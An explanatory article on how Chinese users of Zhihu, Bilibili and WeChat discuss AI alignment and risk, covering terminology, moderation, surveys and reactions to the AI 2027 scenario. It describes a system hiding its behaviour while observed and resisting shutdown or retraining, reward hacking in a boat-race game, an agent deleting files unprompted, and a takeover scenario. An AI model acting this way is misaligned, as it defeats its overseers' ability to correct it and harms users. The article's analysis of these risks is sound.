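# Chinese-language discussion of AI alignment on Zhihu, Bilibili and WeChat

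## The three platforms and the Chinese words for AI risk

On Zhihu, Bilibili and WeChat, three of the most widely used social platforms in China, people discuss whether humans can keep advanced artificial intelligence under control. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site, Bilibili is a video site, and WeChat is a messaging app that also carries articles. The technical side of the question, how to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, is called "alignment" in English and 对齐 (duìqí) in Chinese. Engineers, students, professors, journalists and the research arms of AI companies write about it. All three platforms are commercial and delete posts under rules set by the state.

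### How each platform works

On Zhihu, as on Quora, anyone can post a question and any number of people can answer it. Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, explain that the site puts the answer with the most likes or replies at the top and shows no date for the question. An answer that collected its likes years ago can therefore sit above a better one from last week. Zhihu has since added to this system, and its *2025 Annual Report* describes a ranking algorithm called TopicRank and, on top of it, a model that combines AI with users' reactions to push credible posts up and hold poor ones down. By mid-2026 a large language model was doing part of the grading, according to Zhihu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). An outsider can't tell whether an answer about AI risk is far down the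 page because readers disliked it, the model marked it down or a moderator stepped in.

Most Zhihu users reveal little about themselves except a profession or field, which matters a lot because people visit the site for expert opinion. This format favours insiders and people who can sound like them. The company verifies some of the professions and fields that users claim. In the first half of 2026 it added one kind of certificate for professional competitions and scientific research and another for open-source software. Institutions answer questions too. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found accounts of Microsoft Asia, Amazon and the Chinese AI company iFlytek in threads on AI ethics, and one of the busiest Chinese institutional accounts belonged to Tencent Research Institute, the social research arm of WeChat's owner.

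Zhihu also has a financial interest in the AI industry that its users argue about. *知乎砸15亿元布局AI，还投资了DeepSeek* (毕, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper *National Business Daily*, reported that Zhihu had committed 1.5 billion yuan, about 35% of its cash and short-term investments, to a fund that holds a low single-digit percentage of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers. Zhihu's share of the fund is below 30%, so its indirect stake in DeepSeek is roughly one per cent at most. The company also sells data to AI developers. Nothing suggests that either interest affects how the site ranks posts about AI risk.

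The relevant part of WeChat is the public account (公众号, gōngzhònghào), a channel through which a person or organisation sends articles to subscribers. Articles can include pictures, audio and video and can be as long as an academic paper. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite an estimate of around 8.5 million accounts, some with several million subscribers, and describe the people who run them as mostly a cultural elite with concepts to promote. The format suits long, uninterrupted essays by a single author. Readers can comment, but the account's owner can choose which comments appear, so an article that several readers strongly criticised may show only praise.

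WeChat displays a view count on each article, but past 100,000 it shows only "100k+" (10万+). An article that 110,000 people opened looks the same as one that five million opened, so nobody outside the company can properly rank the most-read articles on AI risk.

Bilibili's videos come largely from its users, whom the site calls uploaders. In 2025, about four million uploaders posted nearly 24 million videos each month, according to Bilibili's *2025 Annual Report*. Some repost foreign talks and interviews with Chinese subtitles, so viewers who know no English can follow a Western researcher's warnings about AI. The site's best-known feature is the "bullet" comment (弹幕, dànmù), a short remark that scrolls across the picture for later viewers at the point in the video where it was posted. The format suits quick reactions, and longer arguments have to go in the ordinary comments below the video.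 Users who want to become "official members" take an entrance exam of 100 questions on community etiquette and assorted topics, according to a Bilibili investor presentation (2026).

Material moves between the platforms. In 2020 a journalism student at Tsinghua University interviewed two young researchers from the AI company Megvii about ethics and posted the video on Bilibili. A widely reposted WeChat article then cited the video as a sign that good rules for AI were within reach, now that young people had started to discuss them.

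### How many people use them

The companies count different things, so their user numbers are hard to compare. WeChat is by far the largest platform, with 1,449 million monthly active accounts at the end of September 2026, according to the third-quarter results of its owner, Tencent (腾讯, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布*, 2026). That total combines the mainland version, Weixin, with the international one. It counts accounts rather than people and includes those used only to message family, so it does not show how many people read public accounts.

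Bilibili had 394 million monthly users and 123.5 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to company results reported in Yicai Global's *Bilibili Gains After Reporting Rise in Revenue, Profit and Record DAUs, MAUs* (2026). Users spent an average of 121 minutes a day on the site. Their average age in 2025 was 26.

Zhihu's size is harder to estimate because the company describes its number of monthly users as "stable" in its 2026 interim results without giving the figure. It does report that 81.5 million people had ever contributed content by the end of June. 第一财经's *知乎2026年Q3财报* (2026) reports a monthly average of 14.1 million paying subscribers in the third quarter and a total of more than a billion pieces of content. The subscription relies heavily on short fiction, so the subscriber count is a poor guide to who reads threads on AI.

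Zhihu's figures on age and sex need even more caution. The annual report said that 73.2% of active users were under 30 and 59.6% were female in December 2025. The interim results six months later gave 51.5% and 46.8%. The user base stayed stable in size, so its makeup can hardly have changed that much in half a year. A change in the counting method seems more likely, and until someone explains the difference, neither pair of figures is much use for describing who takes part in the discussion.

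Zhihu and Bilibili both report that AI is a growing subject on their sites. *知乎2026Q3实现营收6.59亿元* (杨, 2026), an article on the technology news site DoNews, relays Zhihu's statement that long posts about AI rose 300% in a year and that the number of creators from other fields who joined in rose 172%. Bilibili reported that viewers spent 73% more time on AI-related videos in 2025 than in 2024. These categories are broad enough to include chatbot tutorials and robot reviews, and the companies publish the figures to impress investors. The figures show that the audience for AI is large, but they don't measure how much of that audience cares about its dangers.

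### Alignment and catastrophic risk

Alignment is difficult because people can rarely write down exactly what they want. In a well-known example from 2016, researchers at OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by racing well. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. The software was working correctly, and the program scored higher than human players without ever finishing the race.

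This is funny in a boat game, but the worry about catastrophic risk starts from the same gap in a far more capable system. Catastrophic risk here means the possibility that AI causes mass death or that humans permanently lose control. Whatever goal such a system had, it would achieve less of it if people switched it off or retrained it, so it would have a reason to hide its behaviour or prevent them from interfering. Sceptics doubt that real systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly, or expect people to notice the trouble in time. The usual reply is that a capable system might behave well while people are observing it, so there would be little to notice. Some catastrophic risks do not depend on misalignment. For example, a system that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon is doing what its user asked.

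### The Chinese words

对齐 is an ordinary verb meaning to line things up, and Chinese word processors use it for "align left". Staff at Chinese internet companies say it when they want colleagues to agree on a plan, and machine-learning engineers use it for matching pictures with captions. A keyword search for 对齐 therefore returns many results unrelated to AI risk. Writers who want the narrower sense often use 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí), "value alignment". Like the English term, it leaves open whose intentions count, whether the user's, the developer's, the state's or humanity's.

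安全 (ānquán) causes the most confusion, because it covers both "safety" from accidents and "security" from enemies or political threats. Take this sentence:

> 大模型上线前必须通过安全评估。
> (Dà móxíng shàngxiàn qián bìxū tōngguò ānquán pínggū.)

It can mean that a large model must pass a *safety* assessment before release, in which engineers might check that the model will not deceive its users or act beyond its instructions. It can equally mean that the model must pass a *security* assessment, in which officials might check for weaknesses that hackers could exploit and for answers that the government forbids. The grammar does not show which meaning is intended.

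Foreign analysts have disagreed over how to interpret 安全. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, translated in the official English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, took the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers largely agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. His colleague Matt Sheehan argued that the loosely defined term had begun to include international concerns about existential risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and official language, responded in 2025 that both were reading too much into it. He pointed to standards from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, which list 31 "main 安全 risks" that AI developers should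 guard against. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list, and ten of the pledge's signatories contributed to the standards.

Colville then asked three approved Chinese chatbots about exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of western China. Alibaba's model suggested some, mixed with praise for official policy. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and gave a stock reply about the government's work for ethnic minorities, an evasive answer that is the 安全 one under the CAC's standards.

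Colville has the better case on what the regulator puts first, but his evidence does not rule out Singer and Sheehan's reading. A company can worry about both political content and a runaway system under the same heading. His evidence also concerns regulators and companies, so it doesn't establish what a student means by 安全 in a Zhihu answer. The student may mean either sense or both, and readers can tell which only from the rest of the answer.

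失控 (shīkòng) means to go out of control. Chinese speakers use it for cars, crowds, epidemics and tempers. Its subject is usually the thing that goes out of control, as in AI失控, "AI goes out of control", whereas the English phrase "loss of control" describes the people who lose it. In a headline, 失控 may refer to a warehouse robot that knocked over a shelf or a chatbot that insulted a customer. In discussions of alignment, it refers to a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A count of posts containing 失控 will mix these uses unless someone reads the posts.

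可控 (kěkòng), "controllable", looks like its opposite but often refers to something else. Engineers speak of 可控生成, "controllable generation", when a model follows the style or layout a user requested. Official documents often pair the word with 安全, as 安全可控. Again, the word doesn't specify who is in control, so it can refer to the state's hold over a technology as easily as to an engineer's ability to shut it down.

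### Moderation and the limits of the evidence

The state and the companies divide the work of moderation. The CAC sets rules on what may appear and occasionally runs a Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright") campaign against a particular kind of content. The platforms do the daily deleting because the law makes them liable for what their users post. This liability also gives them a reason to delete more than the rules require, since a company loses almost nothing by deleting a post needlessly but may be penalized for missing one. Beyond deletion, Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite research on open propaganda and on paid commentators who covertly steer opinion, though they think diverse views on current affairs still survive on social media.

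All of this limits what anyone can learn from the remaining posts. Once a moderator removes a post, its text is usually lost unless somebody saved a copy. A researcher who finds no threads on some aspect of AI risk cannot tell whether moderators deleted them, users censored themselves for fear of deletion or punishment, or nobody was interested in the subject.

Search results are incomplete even for posts that are still online. Mao and Shi-Kupfer could not easily get data directly from WeChat, so they used Sogou, an outside search engine that covers public accounts. For Zhihu they used another outside engine, Baidu, which returned 760 entries. When Sogou later began to cover Zhihu, it returned 363 entries that Baidu had missed. They could not tell how many posts both engines missed or how the engines selected results. They searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", which would miss a thread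 that mentioned only 对齐 or 失控. They also excluded posts that consisted only of video, audio or images, so studies of this kind tell us more about text than about Bilibili.

Most of the research is also in English, by people who work outside China. Mao and Shi-Kupfer, for instance, wrote from Berlin and Trier. A scholar in Germany can discuss censorship more freely than one in Beijing. But foreign readers tend to want to know whether China shares their fears, and that shapes which questions researchers ask and which posts they quote. Anyone translating a Zhihu post into English also has to choose between "safety" and "security" each time 安全 appears, though the writer may have left open which was meant.

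## Who writes about AI risk and what users fear: counts of posts and surveys

The most detailed count of who writes about the dangers of AI on Zhihu and WeChat, by Mao and Shi-Kupfer, covers posts from November 2014 to the end of 2020, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other researchers have since analyzed far larger sets of comments, but mostly with software that groups words into topics, which reveals little about who wrote what. Surveys include people who never post, but most of their questions are about whether AI does more good than harm, which someone can answer without having thought about whether people can control AI.

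### Posts on AI ethics up to 2020

Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" and found 1,173 articles on WeChat. They removed duplicates, advertisements for books and events, plain news reports and anything without text, which left 395. On Zhihu, they started with 1,123 threads and removed duplicates, one-sentence questions and threads with fewer than three answers. That left 124 questions with three answers each, or 372 posts.

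For each post, the researchers recorded the type of author, any foreign sources, the field of application, and whether the author saw risks, opportunities or both. They also noted up to three reasons and three recommendations. They tested the scheme on 20 posts from each platform, compared results, and then apparently classified one platform each. They don't report how often they agreed, so a small difference between WeChat and Zhihu may only reflect how two people classified posts.

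On WeChat, researchers in AI ethics and governance wrote 47.1% of the articles. Two of the most prolific were Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Zeng Yi, who directed a centre for AI ethics and safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Media accounts wrote 18.2% and the technology industry 18%. Ordinary individuals wrote 6.3%, about the same as government bodies and party media. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found only one environmental charity among the authors and no independent organisation devoted to AI governance.

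On Zhihu, the general public wrote 65.3% of the posts, people from the industry 16.1% and academics 14%. Government accounts wrote three posts (0.8%).

The "general public" category includes everyone who was anonymous, unverified or silent about their work, so an engineer who left the profile blank counts as a member of the public. Zhihu's users are also not representative of China's population. *Affect-inducing cues in risk messages*, a study of emotions on the site during public health emergencies, reports that about 80% of users have at least a bachelor's degree. On WeChat, the search terms probably inflated the academics' share, since people who use the term "AI ethics" in an article often study it for a living.

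The two groups also drew on different sources. About two thirds of the WeChat articles cited American or European sources. They cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction, more than any other rules. They also often cited the European Union's ethics guidelines and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that popularized the argument about catastrophic risk. Zhihu users seldom cited anything foreign except films and television. They mentioned *The Matrix*, *Upgrade* and *Black Mirror*, mostly when worried about a threat to humanity.

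A larger share of posts focused on risks on Zhihu (38.7%) than on WeChat (27.1%). The share focused on opportunities was also larger on Zhihu, at 19.4% against 7.1% on WeChat, where many academic papers took no position. Searching for "ethics" selects for worried posts, so these figures don't show how many users feared AI. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite earlier research which found that AI posts in general largely repeated the official message about economic benefits.

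Eight of the nine kinds of concern they coded appear below, as shares of the concerns on each platform.

| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and liability | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Humanity and human nature | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Jobs | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Systems nobody can explain | 5.6% | 2.3% |

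The row on humanity is the closest to catastrophic risk, but it measures that concern poorly. It combines the fear that AI will outgrow and threaten the human race with the fear that patients and pupils will lose the human touch, while Zhihu users who imagined a self-aware AI manipulating people were counted under "autonomy". Mao and Shi-Kupfer conclude that Zhihu emphasized the future of humanity more than WeChat did, but their percentages for that category are nearly equal and slightly higher for WeChat. Their remark that takeover scenarios were particularly common on Zhihu before 2018 is more useful, though they give no figure for it.

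The platforms differed much more clearly in how often they discussed jobs. Work was the context for 16.4% of Zhihu posts, compared with 4% of WeChat articles. Health care was the most common specific field on WeChat, at 11.6%, largely because of a run of academic papers in 2020, and the least common on Zhihu. Autonomous weapons were the subject of 5% of WeChat articles and almost no Zhihu posts. Mao and Shi-Kupfer attribute this gap to users' lack of interest in subjects remote from their lives, but caution about military topics could also explain it.

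Some of the Zhihu discussion of jobs was Marxist. One user argued that capitalists would keep AI below a certain level of ability, because workers without wages can't buy anything. If the capitalists disappeared, the user wrote, the machines' output would belong to everyone and people would work only because they wanted to. The user treated control of AI as a question of ownership and didn't discuss whether AI itself might stop obeying.

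Recommendations also differed between the two platforms. On WeChat, 63.5% of articles made recommendations, most often that the state should pass laws and set standards. On Zhihu, only 14.2% of posts recommended anything, most often that people should adapt. One user told readers to "learn a bit of programming language properly". This kind of "personal responsibility" advice made up 28.3% of the recommendations on Zhihu and 4.8% on WeChat. However, the Zhihu percentage represents about 15 recommendations, because 53 of the 372 posts made any.

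The main gap in the search terms is posts on alignment. In English, two fairly separate groups of writers use the terms "AI ethics" and "AI alignment", so a search for the first would miss much of the writing on the second. Mao and Shi-Kupfer acknowledge a similar gap for posts that name a particular technology, such as facial recognition, without mentioning "AI". Their figures describe a 2020 debate among ethicists and worried professionals. They don't measure how many people were discussing loss of control elsewhere on the same sites.

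### Comments after ChatGPT

Of the later studies, *Risk Characteristics and Semantic Imagery of Generative AI* (Kuang and Liu, 2024) is the closest to this subject. Kuang and Liu, of Tsinghua University's journalism school, used software to find words that tend to occur together in Zhihu discussions of AI risk. Two themes stood out, the short-term risks of ChatGPT in spreading information and the long-term risks of AI in human society. Users treated AI as a risk that people take on voluntarily and that does little harm, though they felt uncertain about it. The specific risks they named were usually to national security or their own finances. Users proposed to deal with the risk by learning more or by letting the industry develop a common response.

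"Low-harm" is hard to reconcile with a fear of extinction. But this kind of software identifies typical associations, so a few hundred users arguing about catastrophe would barely affect the result among a large number of posts about homework and fake news. The result is good evidence about the average discussion of AI risk on Zhihu but weak evidence about its extremes.

Another Tsinghua study, *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2024), compared 40,618 comments posted on Chinese social platforms before ChatGPT's release with 73,775 posted after it. Both enthusiasm and fear grew, and commenters paid more attention to competition between countries. The study describes the discussion as contradictory, abstract and grandiose, and as unlikely to give officials practical advice. Some of the change may have occurred because ChatGPT brought in people who had never commented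 on AI before.

*A Perspective Study on Chinese Social Media regarding LLM for Education* (2023) found that most users were neutral when they first encountered advanced chatbots, though some feared cheating and a feeling of human inferiority. Attitudes then became more positive as the systems improved. The paper is mainly about education, and the systems of that time could do far less than current ones.

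Researchers have studied Bilibili less. Hou (2024), in *Analysis of ChatGPT Users' Online Comments Based on Topic Emotion*, collected 3,568 comments from videos about ChatGPT and sorted them into four themes: its uses, its technical ability, its impact, and the quality of its writing. The problems Hou identified were competition for jobs, unreliable answers and users' dependence on the tool. None of the themes is specifically about control of AI, although "impact" could include comments about it.

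Two studies of Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, give a sense of how people discuss AI elsewhere on the Chinese internet. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AIGC议题的动态演进与传播结构*, compared discussions of AI-generated content on Weibo and Twitter. Weibo users cared more about its economic and commercial value, while ethics and visions of the future were more prominent on Twitter. *AI冲击何以引发职业焦虑?* ("How does the impact of AI cause job anxiety?") examined Weibo posts from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to the end of 2024. Their tone was mostly negative. Some users feared that they personally weren't good enough, others that AI would replace their whole occupation, and others that mass unemployment would follow. The negative tone is unsurprising in a study about losing work, and it doesn't contradict the first study's finding about commercial value.

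### What the surveys ask

Foreign journalists most often quote a figure from a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

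Many Chinese respondents who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks are still worried about it. In the China summary of the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 69% said the benefits outweighed the risks, and only 10% said the reverse. But 67% were concerned about negative outcomes, and 51% had experienced or observed some. At least 36% must therefore have been concerned while also thinking the benefits were greater.

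Survey results also depend on wording. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 puts the share of people who see AI as more beneficial than harmful above 85% in China and below 45% in the United States, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The rise from 69% to 85% isn't good evidence of growing enthusiasm, because the second kind of question asks about "AI products and services", and a respondent may be thinking of a translation app. The gap between the two countries looks reliable, since it is large in both surveys.

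People are much more pessimistic in surveys about work. *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, a June 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, describes a survey of more than 3,000 internet users that Tencent Research Institute ran in September 2025. Nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their professional skills, and younger respondents reported more anxiety about their occupations.

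The other survey is weaker evidence because it asked about jobs and AI together. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported in 2025 that 71.59% of young respondents were concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology", second only to the cost of housing and living. Someone who wants a better job and has never thought about AI would also say yes.

None of these figures measures concern about extinction or loss of control. The closest is *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which asked people in Germany and China to rate statements about what AI might do. The Chinese sample gave "surpassing human intelligence" a risk score of 40%, the same as AI supervising private life. Misuse by criminals scored 100%, because every respondent who rated it chose the maximum. This suggests that very few people rated each statement, so the scores are weak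 evidence at best. The statement about surpassing human intelligence is also a poor measure of concern about loss of control, because a machine can be more intelligent than people and still do what they tell it.

By 2019, American researchers had asked more directly about catastrophic risk. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, cites a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in which 34% of Americans thought high-level AI might be harmful and 12% feared a catastrophe. Surveys show that the Chinese public is less worried than Americans about AI in general, but without a matching Chinese figure, it is unclear whether it is also less worried about catastrophe.

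### "AI anxiety" on WeChat

In mid-2026 the phrase "AI anxiety" was trending on WeChat, according to the news site Semafor. It circulated with a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, that people will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI. Rui Ma, who runs a firm that researches Chinese technology, describes the feeling as a fear of being obsolete.

Earlier that year, thousands of people queued or paid programmers to install OpenClaw, an AI agent that can organise email and book travel. Poe Zhao, an analyst in Beijing, told Semafor that the craze was "closer to grassroots career panic", though many outsiders mistook it for the usual Chinese enthusiasm about new technology. People went on worrying about their skills after the craze, which faded when users discovered that the agent could delete their files unprompted, a small but real case of AI acting outside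 its instructions.

Users also joke about AI replacing workers. ChinaTalk describes a program called colleague.skill, which promises to "distill" co-workers so that they keep delivering value after AI has replaced them. Just before the 2026 university entrance exam, the psychologist Yang Rui published an essay arguing that schools turn children into tools by training them to care only about what will be on the test, and that AI is simply a better tool. The essay passed 100,000 views on WeChat.

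Some of ChinaTalk's interviewees doubt that the anxiety is about AI. Wang Hanyang, a writer who used to run an AI company, blames the end of fast growth, which he says has left young people without guaranteed rewards and with little else to aim for. Selena Guo, who researches technology and society at China Policy, a Beijing-focused advisory firm, says white-collar workers are too busy competing with each other to debate what AI will do to society. If they are right, a rising count of posts about "AI anxiety" would mostly reflect the job market rather than fear of AI.

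Zhihu users are probably more worried about AI taking jobs than the Chinese public as a whole. Current AI mostly threatens desk work, and Zhihu overrepresents graduates, who are more likely to do it. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47% in the United States.

By 2020, risk-focused posts in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's Zhihu sample already outnumbered hopeful ones by two to one, and jobs were the second most common concern. Semafor therefore overstates when it calls the current unease about AI the first time in living memory that a new technology has met with apprehension in China.

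### Why Chinese users seem optimistic

The New York Times first points to products in its explanation. Chinese companies have built AI into apps for maps, shopping and hospital visits, and most of their leading models are free, so people notice the benefits while unemployment and inequality still feel far away. The survey figures fit this fairly well, since 82% of Chinese respondents had experienced or observed benefits. At work, 93% of employees used AI intentionally and 76% reported gains in efficiency, quality and innovation, according to KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The most common harm was an inaccurate result, which is rarely serious. Still, people who like AI will also use it more, so the figures don't prove that using AI made people like it.

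The state has also promoted AI heavily. A plan from August 2025 aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some parents told The New York Times that they were comfortable with AI toys because the government wouldn't allow a model to produce anything harmful. In the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 69% of Chinese respondents thought current safeguards were sufficient, though only 49% knew of any rules on AI. At least a fifth therefore trusted safeguards without knowing of any rules, and their confidence probably comes from faith in the authorities. Yet 63% said AI needs regulation, and 86% wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation. These people expect the state to restrain AI, which is different from believing its promotion of the technology.

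Pride in DeepSeek can explain very little of the 69%, because the company's breakthrough model, R1, came out on 20 January 2025 and the survey's fieldwork ended the same month. These discussions give national pride a lot of credit, and ChinaTalk's sources trace much of that pride to DeepSeek. It may have raised the figures in later polls.

Other writers offer memories of poverty as an explanation. Afra Wang, a technology writer quoted in The New York Times, has a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops compulsively on her phone. People who have seen that much improvement may expect more of it. This is consistent with Tencent's survey, in which young people, who don't remember the poverty, are the most anxious. But they are also the ones applying for the junior office jobs that AI threatens, which would produce the same age pattern.

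*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a study that found support for AI at 84.5% in India, 82.7% in Singapore and 80.1% in Taiwan, but only 43.4% in France. The review links high support to trust in institutions and optimism about technology. Rapid economic growth evidently doesn't guarantee either, since Poland and the Czech Republic have grown quickly within living memory, as have India, Singapore and Taiwan, but their support was about 53%.

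Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (2026) that the lack of visible opposition to AI in China reflects control rather than consent. Wang lists articles that the state has censored, including calls for the government to allow foreign AI tools, questions about whether China was becoming an "AI island", and warnings that AI would lower the quality of creative work. China also has no independent unions or digital rights groups that could turn private complaints into a campaign. Censorship and the lack of such groups explain the absence of a movement very well. They explain the polls less well, because Taiwan and India show similar or higher support without Chinese censorship, and because two thirds of Chinese respondents were willing to tell a pollster that they were concerned.

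Polls can't refute one version of Wang's argument, in which censorship changes what people read as well as what they dare to say. Someone who has never come across a serious criticism of AI may be sincerely optimistic. She also accepts that complaints about lost jobs and scams can still appear, especially when the writer frames them as responsible governance. Under such censorship, people would talk readily about jobs and rarely about surveillance, but they would do the same if they simply cared more about jobs.

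Asterisk argues that much of the enthusiasm for AI is resignation. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million people had lost their jobs in China's state sector. Officials presented the change as inevitable, and many people concluded that those who failed to adapt had themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that people must take up each new thing now or be left behind forever. People once thought this way about English, and then about coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Someone with this mentality can think AI is beneficial and also fear it, but their answer to a question about benefits and drawbacks will show only that they think it is beneficial.

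This explanation best accounts for hope and fear in the same people, and several of the counts support it. Asterisk reports that 49% of Chinese respondents believe AI will replace jobs, even though nearly all accept the technology. Zhihu users were already telling each other to adapt in 2020, and four years later Kuang and Liu found that self-education was among the main responses to AI risk. Deloitte's *德勤全球2026年Z世代与千禧一代调研报告* (2026), a survey of Gen Z and millennial workers, found that young people on the mainland are dealing with pressure at work by improving their skills and using AI.

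This argument rests on history, with pop lyrics among its evidence, and nobody has tested it directly. Anxious workers also learn new skills in many countries that never had China's layoffs, and the slogan that spread on WeChat came from an American company. Kuang and Liu also found that Zhihu users see AI as a risk people choose to take, which is the opposite of something they must not miss. A pollster could partly test the argument by asking people who call AI beneficial whether they would keep using it if their colleagues stopped.

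## What is argued in Zhihu threads and Bilibili videos: close readings

Polls and word counts can measure how people feel about AI, but learning their reasons requires reading what they write. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (April 2025) is the fullest attempt to do this for Zhihu and Bilibili, and it covers nine Chinese reactions to a single American report.

That document, *AI 2027*, is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems far exceed human ability. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, has less computing power, and Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's technology. Each country cuts corners on safety because it fears the other. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown"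 ending, a small American committee gets its AI aligned just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. This ending also includes protests against the Chinese government in 2030.

### Nine reactions, mostly from four days

The researchers searched news outlets, video sites, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, then used Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, to find more. They concentrated on 4 to 7 April 2025, the first days after the scenario came out, and ended up with one news article (from the WeChat newsletter AI Era), one Zhihu thread, two Bilibili videos, a Weibo post and four blog posts.

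Nine items can show that people made certain arguments, but not how common those arguments were. Because the items are early, the study would have missed any careful rebuttal or well-produced explainer video that took weeks to make. Every item also responds to a story in which China steals and falls behind, so complaints about hostility to China were bound to come up more often than in a general thread about alignment.

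The nine items aren't independent of each other either. Several describe *AI 2027* as 76 pages long, when it has 71, which suggests that their writers copied from one another. One of these, a blog post on a small site called Yumiok, also leaves out China. Its author may have done so out of caution, or may have summarised an article that had already left it out.

Few people engaged with the videos or with the blog posts that have known figures, but the Zhihu thread had 155,480 views, and the number of people who read the AI Era article is not public. The researchers' conclusion that few people engaged with any of this material is therefore too broad.

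### The Zhihu thread

A user opened the thread on 4 April by asking 如何评价 OpenAI 前研究员的 AI 2027 预测? ("What do you think of the former OpenAI researcher's AI 2027 predictions?"). It had at least 36 answers and 238 followers when the researchers studied it. They recorded that it was locked by 7 April because Zhihu had accepted it as a trending post, so the answers are first impressions.

The study names five of the people who answered and quotes a sixth, but it doesn't report how many likes each answer had or how far down the page it appeared. Readers therefore can't tell whether most visitors saw a given argument or hardly anyone did.

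Hu Yiming, whose answer gets the most space in the study, accepts that AI may progress quickly but questions the scenario's assumptions about how difficult alignment is. The researchers don't specify whether Hu thinks it is harder or easier than the scenario assumes. If it is harder, the committee in the slowdown ending probably fails, and that ending is too optimistic. If it is easier, OpenBrain's AI may never turn against people, which would remove the cause of the extinction ending. Another user, Zhang Shengwu, argues that political instability and human behaviour could change both the timing and the prospects for alignment in ways the scenario doesn't capture.

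These are arguments about AI, though the study only outlines them. A Chinese essay from outside Zhihu, *value alignment is a pseudo concept*, goes further and rejects the usual way of describing the problem. Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute, argues in it that humanity is not a single subject and that alignment doesn't run only from people to machines. The first point is a serious difficulty for anyone who proposes to give a machine "human values", since people disagree about what those are. It has less force against the narrower problem of getting a system to do what its developers want. For example, the OpenAI researchers with the boat-racing game all wanted the boat to finish the race, but their program still went round in circles.

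**Closed development.** Hu also warns against closed development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A closed developer doesn't share its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Hu places *AI 2027* within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" in circles around OpenAI. The term refers to the idea that one country should build AGI first and guard it, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the secret Manhattan Project.

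Secrecy is worrying for two separate reasons. Outsiders can't check a closed model for faults, and its owner may gain power over everyone who depends on it. The first reason bears directly on alignment. The second is about who controls AI, and it would remain a problem even if AI obeyed its owner perfectly. The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that the developer can't recall them, so if the model turns out to be dangerous, everyone who downloaded it still has it.

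Trisimo Cui Simo and Zhao Ling dismiss the forecast as "semi-science fiction" and suggest that its purpose may be to influence American policy. The first charge would be an argument about AI if they had explained why some step in the story couldn't happen, but the study records no such explanation. The second charge is only about motives. It may well be correct, but it would prove very little, because people who sincerely expect a catastrophe also have good reason to lobby governments.

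Arima Kana is also critical of the forecast but takes it more seriously than these users do, because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions were accurate. In 2021 he published predictions for the years up to 2026. According to a column in Taiwan's *Business Weekly*, which the columnist posted in the comments under the April 2025 study, Kokotajlo foresaw the popularity of conversational AI and American limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

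This is a reasonable way to decide whose forecast to read, and a better one than guessing at the author's motives. But his correct predictions were about what AI would be able to do and how governments would respond. The extinction ending depends on what a superhuman system would try to do, and nobody has a record of predicting that.

The most common complaint, according to the researchers, was that the scenario is biased against China. One user, who said Chinese immigrants made up 28% of OpenAI, asked "why do former OpenAI people hate China?" Hu also criticised the scenario's treatment of China, especially on semiconductor controls. Some users went beyond the forecast and said Beijing should "reunite with Taiwan" or take a harder line against the United States.

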